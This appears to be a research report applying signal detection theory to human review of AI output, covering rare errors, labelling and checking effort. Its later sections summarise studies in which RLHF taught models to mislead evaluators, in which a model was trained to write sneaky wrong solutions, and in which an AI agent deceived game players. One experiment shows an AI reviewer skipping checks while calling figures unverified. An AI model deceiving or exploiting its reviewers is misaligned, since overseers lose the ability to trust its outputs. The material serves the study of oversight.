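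odds = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is cheaper than approving, on average, when the odds multiplied by M exceed A. The reviewer should therefore reject every output whose likelihood ratio is above

β* = (1 − p)/p × A/M

Because ln β = c × d', the best criterion is

c* = ln(β*)/d'

Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At a base rate of 10%, β* is 9 and c* is ln(9)/2, or about 1.1. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c* = −0.1, so a reviewer using this optimal criterion catches 46% of the errors. The table gives the results for other base rates and for cases where one mistake is worse than the other.

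| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c* | Errors caught (H) | Sound outputs rejected (F) | Rejected outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

When a miss and a false alarm do equal harm and only 1% of outputs are bad, review helps very little. Approving all of 10,000 outputs lets through 100 bad ones. A reviewer with a d' of 2 who uses the best criterion still misses 90 and wrongly flags 5 good outputs, for a total of 95 mistakes. A reviewer with a d' of 1 should approve practically everything. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, since it can be the right response to rare errors when a miss does no more harm than a false alarm.

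A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. For example, sending a patient a letter with the wrong dose is worse than having a colleague reread a correct one. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity of errors at a base rate of 1%, and the best criterion returns to 0. The reviewer then catches 84 of the 100 errors but also rejects about 1,570 sound outputs.

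### How many rejections are right

The last column of the table is the predictive value of a rejection, meaning the share of rejected outputs that really are bad:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Only 5% of rejections are correct in the last row, compared with 84% in the first, although the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion are the same. The reviewer is already using the best criterion given the consequences of missed errors and unnecessary rejections, and a higher one would let more errors through. But a manager who sees that 19 out of 20 rejections were unnecessary may conclude that the reviewer is too strict.

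A reviewer with better discrimination catches more errors and rejects fewer sound outputs. With a d' of 3 and a criterion of 0, the reviewer would catch 93% of the errors and reject 7% of the sound outputs, which raises the predictive value to 12%. Most rejections would still be false alarms, because sound outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

If the person who handles rejected outputs learns that nearly all of them are fine, they may start approving them without checking carefully, and the errors that the first reviewer caught will get through anyway. A false alarm does little harm if a colleague just takes another two minutes to look, but much more if it stops a product launch.

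### Searching for rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, started much of the research on this. People in that study missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the displays and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

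People miss very rare items even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some rare items may have been harder to see, but if rarity is the cause, someone reviewing AI output could notice invented references that appear every week but miss a kind of error that appears once a year.

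The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, which kept the cancer rate at about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, at a cancer rate of 50%.

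| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, seven of which were found by all six laboratory readers. The d' and c values, calculated here from the average rates, suggest a higher criterion in the clinic but also somewhat lower sensitivity. The evidence that only the criterion changed is therefore incomplete, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

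Besides the frequency of cancer, the clinic and the laboratory differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in detection, since it should have been higher in the clinic. The researchers could not have made cancer common in the clinic without the radiologists noticing, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would have required thousands of healthy cases.

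### Fingerprints and forensic trainees

With fingerprints, researchers can change the base rate alone. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs of prints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% came from the same finger. People were more likely to dismiss a true match when matches were rare, and more likely to accept a false one when non-matches were rare. The base rate mostly changed their criterion, meaning how readily they called a pair a match, and did so only among the half of participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right.

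In a follow-up study, *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) tested whether training protects people from missing rare non-matches. They recruited 116 forensic science students and 108 people without such training, and gave everyone feedback after each pair of fingerprints. Non-matches made up either 50% or 10% of the pairs. The table treats a non-match as the signal because it is the rare event that people have to notice.

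| Non-matches | Non-matches missed | Matches wrongly rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 45% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% of pairs | 70% | 13% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The trainees were slightly better than the novices at telling matches from non-matches, but rarity had just as much effect on how readily they called two prints a match. Rating the similarity of five areas of each print before answering, a method that improves face comparison, made no difference either. The trainees had spent an average of 20 months on their courses, and only half had studied fingerprints, so the result doesn't show how practising examiners would respond.

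These people still rejected far more pairs than they should have to maximise accuracy. For a d' of about 0.7 and a base rate of 10%, the formula gives a best criterion of about 3 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and theirs was below 1. They were wrong on about 19 pairs in 100, whereas someone who answered "match" every time would have been wrong on 10. Their shift towards "match" was too small to maximise accuracy, but too large for anyone who mainly wants to avoid accusing an innocent person. Whether the low-prevalence effect is a bias or a sensible adjustment therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

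### A higher criterion or an early end to the search

People might miss rare targets because they see them but need more evidence before reporting them, or because they stop searching too soon. For example, a reviewer of AI output could notice an odd figure and decide it is probably fine, or stop reading before reaching it.

The two explanations predict different scores. Dina, the invented reviewer with a d' of 2.5, rejects 84% of bad outputs and 7% of sound ones. If she stops searching half of her outputs before finding anything and approves them, both rates halve, to 42% and 3.5%. Her measured d' falls to 1.6 and her criterion (c) rises to 1.0. If she instead searches every output fully but raises her criterion until she rejects only 42% of bad outputs, she rejects about 0.4% of sound ones and her d' stays at 2.5.

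Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in 1–30% of displays with one in which they appeared in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity, the ability to distinguish displays with a target from those without, did not change reliably. The criterion shifted more when the difference in frequency was larger, but neither professional experience nor a time limit significantly affected the shift.

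The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed to include them. Still, only a great deal of missing evidence would reduce an effect this large to zero.

Response times suggest that people miss rare targets partly because they stop searching early. In Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, people answered "absent" faster when targets were rarer, but the time they took to report a target didn't change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence people need to call an item a target and how long they search before giving up.

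People may also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare because they start closer to that answer, not because they cut the search short. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes low prevalence as moving the starting point of the accumulation model towards "not a target". *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early quitting as the explanation, at least for dynamic search, in which the display changes as people look.

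Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. Slowing people down should help if they miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too soon. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was placing short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback among long runs without feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as would happen if people needed less evidence to report a target.

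On balance, the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets in brief visual searches more because they require stronger evidence before reporting one than because they stop searching too soon. Stopping too soon could matter more in AI review, because a reviewer has many more chances to do so in a 30-page report than when comparing a pair of fingerprints.

### How reviewers learn that errors are rare

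In the meta-analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that after a long run of correct "absent" answers, people learn to expect nothing to be there. In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. When one category becomes scarce in a sorting task, people may start counting borderline items as members of it.

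Feedback can also make people too ready to report a problem. In a mammogram-reading experiment by Kunar and colleagues (cited by Caruso and colleagues), people reported cancer too readily after seeing summaries that exaggerated how much they had missed.

People who review AI output rarely get immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the effect on them. But they can learn in other ways that errors are rare, for example from a supplier who advertises 99% accuracy. A reviewer who judges the error rate from the number of errors she has flagged will also underestimate it if her misses outnumber her false alarms.

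A reanalysis by Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, suggests that people can respond strongly to how rare a target is even without feedback. In the original experiment, students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or not. They were told what share of the cells in each block were blasts, and they received no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts. They could also see for themselves that blasts were rare, so the result doesn't show that the stated figure alone caused the misses.

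### Labelling rare events for AI

The blood-cell experiment is directly relevant to AI because developers often train systems on labels from people. If the labellers overlook rare cases, the system may learn to overlook them too. Developers commonly ask several people to label each case and use the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out.

Majority voting made the misses worse when blasts were at 10%. If each of three people has a chance h of catching an error, and they judge independently, the majority catches it with a chance of

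h³ + 3h²(1 − h)

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer catches less than half of them. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors, a majority of three would catch 22%, and a majority of seven only 13%. Because each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to miss it too.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels were blasts. A third of the images users saw were test images with known answers. Users got feedback on these test images, and their answers to them determined their ranking. The researchers varied the share of test images that were blasts (20% or 50%) and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer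 or a probability.

When 20% of the test images were blasts, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When half the test images were blasts, users missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though blasts were no more common among the unlabelled images than before. The feedback had changed how readily users called a cell a blast. An employer could do something similar by planting errors, which the section on organising review discusses.

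Asking for probabilities helped once the researchers averaged nine people's answers. A yes-or-no vote discards the difference between a user who thinks a blast is 40% likely and one who thinks it is 2% likely, whereas an average keeps it. The averages were still too low, so the researchers corrected them with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β take the values that best fit the images with known answers. (This β is a constant, unrelated to the likelihood ratio.) If α is 1 and β is 1.1, a stated 30% becomes 56%, so a cell the group had classed as harmless now counts as a blast.

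| Labels, with 20% blasts among the test images | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% |
| Nine people, share of yes votes | 28% |
| One person, corrected probabilities | about 60% |
| Nine people, probabilities corrected individually and as a group | about 9% |

Correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse. Epping and colleagues point out that each person had judged only a modest number of test images, which makes an individual correction unstable. When they added a correction for the whole group, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. That corresponds to a d' of about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 for one person answering yes or no.

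Pooling graded opinions raised d', and the group correction then moved the criterion to a better place. The correction raises or lowers every probability without changing the order of the images, so it changes only the criterion, not d'. Image-recognition models trained on the corrected labels also missed fewer blasts than models trained on yes-or-no labels.

The method suits work in which many people can judge each case within seconds and the organisation already knows the answers to a good sample of cases. An employer with only two lawyers checking AI-drafted contracts can't average nine opinions. The lawyers could still give probabilities instead of approving or rejecting each contract, and the employer could then set the cut-off for approval based on what each kind of mistake would cost.

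### Expecting few errors means checking less

A higher criterion changes how a reviewer judges evidence, and the expected error rate can also change how much evidence they collect. Lijo uses the search formula from the previous section, in which a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, to derive how long a draft is worth checking.

Let p be the chance that the draft contains a defect, R the minutes needed to repair a defect that the reviewer finds, and D the minutes lost later if it gets through. After V minutes without finding anything, another minute of checking finds a defect with a chance of about p × e^(−V/κ)/κ and then saves D − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from another minute falls to one minute, which happens after

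V* = κ × ln(p/p₀), where p₀ = κ/(D − R)

When the error rate p is below a threshold p₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Above the threshold, the reviewer misses a share p₀/p of the defects, so the share missed falls as errors become more common. In Lijo's example, checking takes 5 minutes, repairing a defect takes 10 minutes and missing one loses 600 minutes, so p₀ is 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Defects missed | Drafts sent out with a defect |
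|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 3% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 28% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the change only saves the reviewer time and doesn't make the finished work more reliable. This is still the best policy given how time and errors are weighted here, provided that the reviewer knows the true error rate.

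If the error rate is 30% but the reviewer believes it is 3%, she checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8. She then misses 28% of the defects instead of 3%, so 8.5% of the drafts go out with a defect. She saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra defects turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing that the AI errs ten times as often as it does, loses only 7 minutes per draft.

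Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short briefs with nine financial figures each. It could look up the correct value of one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 drafts under instructions that stated different error rates. Twelve of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions correctly gave the error rate as 30%, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review and missed none of the wrong figures. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookup in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 wrong figures.

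The reviewer model failed to correct the figure only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified but checked nothing.

In another part of the experiment, where the model always knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula predicts. At an error rate of 2% it usually made none, and at 10% or more it made all nine.

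People may behave differently from the AI reviewer, which could compare the costs because they were written into its instructions. A person may instead check out of habit, conscientiousness or fear of blame. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. This supports the general idea, but no human experiment has yet tested the formula.

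### When a better AI leaves more of its errors uncaught

If an AI makes fewer errors and its reviewers respond by demanding more evidence or checking less, they catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. In the example where misses and false alarms are equally bad, the share missed rises from 54% to 90% when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

When the AI makes fewer errors, the total number missed normally still falls or stays the same. In that example, it drops from about 540 to 90 per 10,000 outputs. In Lijo's basic model, it stays level until checking is no longer worthwhile, then falls. It can rise slightly if reviewers stop checking as soon as they find one defect. In that version of the model, 0.60% of drafts go out with a defect when the AI's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%.

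The number of undetected errors rises sharply when reviewers' trust in an AI grows faster than its reliability. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but a good benchmark score leads reviewers to believe it is now 0.5%. Given the costs in the table, they stop checking, so 5% of drafts go out with a defect, compared with 0.85% before the improvement.

If something other than the expected error rate determines how reviewers work, they won't necessarily catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. For example, an employer can require them to look up every reference, however reliable the AI has become. This rule works best when the search has a definite end, as it did for the AI reviewer with nine figures to check. The share can also hold steady if a miss becomes more serious as errors become rarer. But if the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, a miss has to become 11 times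 as serious, relative to a false alarm, to keep the best criterion in the same place.

An employer who wants to reduce checking therefore needs evidence of the error rate on its own kind of work. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% in the example, the employer would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no defects.

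## When the output is persuasive or deceptive

AI outputs can be harder to review than fingerprints. Two people's prints may look alike, but nobody made them alike to fool the examiner. Developers train many AI systems on people's approval, which favours mistakes that people fail to notice. A system can also produce a falsehood because that falsehood misleads people.

Suppose an AI-written report gives a company's revenue as €48 million when the accounts show €43 million. If the system misread a table, this is an honest error. The figure may look plausible, but it wasn't selected for that. Training may instead have taught the system to supply confident figures because raters preferred reports that contained them, which can happen without any intention to mislead. In deliberate deception, the system has the right figure but gives the wrong one so that the reader will believe it.

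The €48 million figure looks the same to the reviewer in each case, and the reviewer should reject it whatever its origin, but knowing the origin helps predict the next mistake. Honest errors occur where the system performs poorly, errors from training on approval occur where raters judge poorly, and a deceiver's falsehoods occur where they serve its goal.

An output can deceive without containing a false statement. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises seven theories, one of which, information manipulation theory, predicts that people deceive mostly by leaving things out. If a company report omits a lawsuit but is otherwise accurate, a reviewer who checks every sentence against the company's accounts will find nothing wrong. A test of reviewers therefore has to count a misleading output as bad even when every statement in it is true.

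### How persuasive outputs move the curves

Beth, the invented reviewer with a d' of 1.5, rejects 84% of bad outputs and 31% of sound ones. Her cut-off lies half a unit above the peak for sound outputs. The table shows how her scores change when the outputs change but she and her cut-off stay the same.

| | Bad outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
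| All outputs look 1 unit less suspicious | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Only bad outputs look 1 unit less suspicious | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only bad outputs look 2 units less suspicious | 16% | 31% | −0.5 | 0.75 |

When all outputs become more convincing, Beth gets the same scores as Amir, who is as skilled as she is but needs more evidence before rejecting an output. When only the bad outputs become more convincing, she gets the same scores as Carl, who is much less skilled. In the last row, bad outputs look better than sound ones and her d' is negative, so she would do better by reversing her decisions.

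Her criterion score rises in every case because c is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, which moves with the curves. An employer who saw only the new scores might conclude that Beth had become lenient or less skilled. The employer could find out by giving her the old test set again. If she scores as she did before, her new scores reflect a change in the outputs rather than in her judgment.

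Training on approval rewards outputs for looking good whether they are sound or bad, so it probably makes both more convincing. Bad outputs may gain more because they had more faults to hide. Deception can make bad outputs more convincing than sound ones, because a deceiver can choose whatever is easiest to believe, while an honest system has to report the facts even when they look odd.

### Training on approval

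The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the system until its outputs score highly. If Beth's decisions guided the training, the 16 bad outputs in 100 that she approves would count as successes, and the system would produce more like them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This happens if, before training, sycophantic answers are more common among the system's highly rated answers than among all its answers. For example, if 30 of 100 answers go along with a user's mistake but 5 of the 10 best-rated ones do, training pushes the share of sycophantic answers above 30%.

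*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who check a model's outputs. The two models trained for the study were small even for 2024, so the results are historical and don't describe current systems.

One model answered two-choice questions about passages of nearly 4,000 words and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. All evaluators earned more for correct judgements and were not told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

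The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the evaluators' habit of trying a few simple cases.

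| | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues call the approval of a wrong output a "false positive", which this report calls a miss. They calculated the miss rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

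The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, and carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 for those it wrote before) and tried slightly more test cases. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model or did careless work.

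The outputs were harder to fault after training. Previously, an argument for a wrong answer might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. The new arguments were more consistent, and their evidence, some of it invented, was more convincing. Wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's own tests but failed about 73% of the full set.

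Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Correctness rose, and misses increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the increase in misses came from rewarding outputs for looking correct, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers never varied the time limit, so the study can't show how much of the problem more time would solve. Reading the whole passage takes about a quarter of an hour, so people with three minutes could do little more than search for the relevant part. Panels of three to five people without a time limit produced the correct answers, so readers with enough time could evidently find them.

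### Did evaluators lose sensitivity or shift their criterion?

Calculating d' and c requires the false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't report. A rough estimate is possible for the general reward, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put the share of correct answers at about 52% before training and 50% after. If q is that share, then

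share of wrong judgements = (1 − q)(1 − H) + qF

Before training, 0.408 = 0.48 × 0.467 + 0.52 × F, so F is 35%. The same calculation gives 26% after training.

| | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53% | 35% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After | 30% | 26% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Evaluators had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training, and almost none afterwards. The estimate mixes miss rates from a subset of questions with error rates from all of them, and it implies a larger rise in approval than the 9.4 points the paper reports. Adjusting the final rates to match the reported rise gives an H of 36% and an F of 33%, so d' is again 0.1, but c is only 0.4. The fall in sensitivity is therefore better supported than the exact rise in the criterion. With either set of figures, the two-curve model implies that both right and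 wrong answers came to look less suspicious, and that the change was larger for wrong answers.

The estimate also shows that approval was a weak sign that an answer was correct. Before training, 40% of approved answers were wrong, compared with 48% of all answers. After training, the figures were 49% and 50%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the share of approved answers that are wrong "false trust". This measure depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are wrong. In that study, people accepted more answers when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the merits of an answer and lowest when it also gave the drawbacks.

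### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that ordinary training would have produced such misleading answers. In the study's code, they found that the training had cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were given no passage. A system trained this way can learn to sound convincing but can't learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

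The critics then retrained a newer model with whole passages and the general reward. Correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, correctness stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore mattered, but so did the choice of model or prompt. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but about a third of its problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

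Wen and colleagues reply that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes someone with three minutes and a long passage. But a developer who has the passage would normally let the system read it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often normal training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

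The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections do not undermine its central measurement. Paid and screened evaluators approved many more wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive.

Other experiments provide similar but more limited evidence. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased misleading language, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. On political questions, these increases ranged from about 4 to 10%. The study didn't test whether reviewers could still spot the misleading language.

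Researchers can also deliberately train models to deceive. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "sneaky" model learned to write convincing but wrong solutions. As training went on, the errors took up less of each solution, and people working under a time limit found them harder to spot.

A result from Wen and colleagues suggests that planted deception is a poor substitute for the effects of training on approval. They tested a method that looks for signs of deceit in a model's internal activity. It recognised wrong programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) when they came from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did hardly better than guessing on the approval-trained model. One possible reason is that a model trained to sound right may not internally represent its answer as false.

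### How well people detect lies

Research on human liars offers a baseline for how well people detect deliberate deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges mostly watched or listened to strangers for about a minute, with no special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 47% of the lies and believing 61% of the truths.

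People correctly judged 47% of lies to be lies (the hit rate) and wrongly judged 39% of true statements to be lies (the false-alarm rate). The average d' was 0.24, about a sixth of Beth's. The two rates imply a c of about 0.2, a slight leaning towards belief that psychologists call truth bias.

Studies differed more in how suspicious people were than in how well they told lies from truths. Where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths.

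In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts were no more accurate than laypeople at judging whether the same statements were true. Across the wider set of studies, experts believed 52% of statements, compared with 56% for laypeople. Experts also appeared to be about one percentage point more accurate, but that lead disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experience may help fingerprint examiners more because they have ridges to compare, while a lie may leave no similar visible evidence.

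Markowitz and Levine describe most behavioural signs of lying as faint and unreliable. They also had AI models judge 700 statements with the help of the seven theories of deception. Accuracy stayed at about 54.5%, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory. The theories changed the criterion and left sensitivity where it was. (The next section covers AI lie detectors as aids. People guided by a good one can do worse than the detector alone, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found.)

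People also look for signs of lying that a language model is unlikely to show. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), they strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, which fluent text doesn't give. *The Source of the Truth Bias*, a series of four experiments, found no link between people's bias toward believing others and how much time they had to think. It instead supports the idea that people believe statements that seem internally consistent. If so, giving a reviewer more time to read a consistent falsehood won't help unless the reviewer compares it with something outside the text.

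Bond and DePaulo report that people usually discover everyday lies through physical evidence or other people, typically after days, weeks or months. When asked about a lie they discovered, people seldom mention how the liar behaved while telling it. The 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to judgements based on impressions. A reviewer who can check the revenue in the accounts has a much easier task, at least for statements that the accounts cover.

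### An interrogation game

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise a deceptive AI by questioning it. Visitors to an Italian science festival played detective in a short fictional case, such as the theft of bank passwords. They could ask each of two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, up to four questions. They knew that one agent was allowed to deceive and the other was instructed to tell the truth. They then chose which agent to shut off.

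In 415 completed sessions, players chose correctly 235 times, or 56.6%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so players did slightly better than guessing. The score isn't directly comparable with the 54% for human lies, because comparing two candidates is easier than judging one. For a choice between two, detection theory gives

d' = √2 × z(share correct)

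An accuracy of 56.6% corresponds to a d' of 0.23, almost exactly the average that Bond and DePaulo found for people detecting other people's lies. The match may be a coincidence, given how different the tasks are.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about 65% of sessions, players asked both agents much the same questions, but this made no significant difference. Players who directly accused an agent were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Asking about facts of the case didn't help either, perhaps because both agents knew them equally well.

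The deceptive agent's style did give it away to some extent.

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Questions put back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Hedging expressions such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Share of answers with a hedge | 17% | 30% |

A statistical model that used these signs and the number of ellipses picked out the deceiver in 75.6% of sessions (a d' of about 1.0). Choosing the agent that wrote fewer words worked 60.8% of the time. Candussio and colleagues conclude that players looked for contradictions in the agents' claims and overlooked how the agents spoke.

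The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The statistical model learned from hundreds of sessions labeled with the deceiver's identity, while players were given only the rules. The signs may also be specific to this model playing these three stories in Italian. A reviewer who learned to distrust hedging could reject honest systems that admit uncertainty.

Each sign is also weak on its own. Hedges are 1.8 times as common in deceptive answers as in truthful ones. In the game, where half the agents are deceptive, a hedge in one answer raises the chance of deception from 50% to 64%. If one output in 100 were deceptive, a hedge would raise the chance only from 1% to 1.8%.

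### When nobody announces the deception

RogueAI's players knew that exactly one of the two agents was deceptive. A reviewer at work usually has only one output, no honest version to compare it with, and no reason to expect deception. The game therefore measures how well people identify a deceptive agent when they know there is one, but not whether they would suspect deception on their own. Because players had to accuse one agent, their scores couldn't reflect truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest.

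Telling people that deception is present probably helps them detect it. Bond and DePaulo note that laboratory studies force people to decide whether a statement is true, whereas in daily life people accept much of what they hear without asking. According to Levine's truth-default theory, this habit is sensible because most communication is honest. In signal detection terms, when deception is rare, it makes sense to set a high criterion, which means requiring strong evidence before judging a statement deceptive.

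If a reviewer has the players' d' of 0.23 and a neutral criterion, and one output in 100 is deceptive, she rejects about 55% of the deceptive outputs but also about 45% of the honest ones. Only 1.2% of the outputs she rejects are deceptive, compared with 1% if she picked at random. General suspicion therefore helps very little against rare deception. She needs evidence that distinguishes deceptive outputs from honest ones much better than style does.

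In other respects the game was harder than real review. Players couldn't consult server logs or interview a witness, while a code reviewer can run the program and an accountant can ask for the invoice. Real reviewers could therefore do better than 56.6%. It's also unclear whether GPT-4.1, when told to play a culprit, resembles a system that learned to deceive in training.

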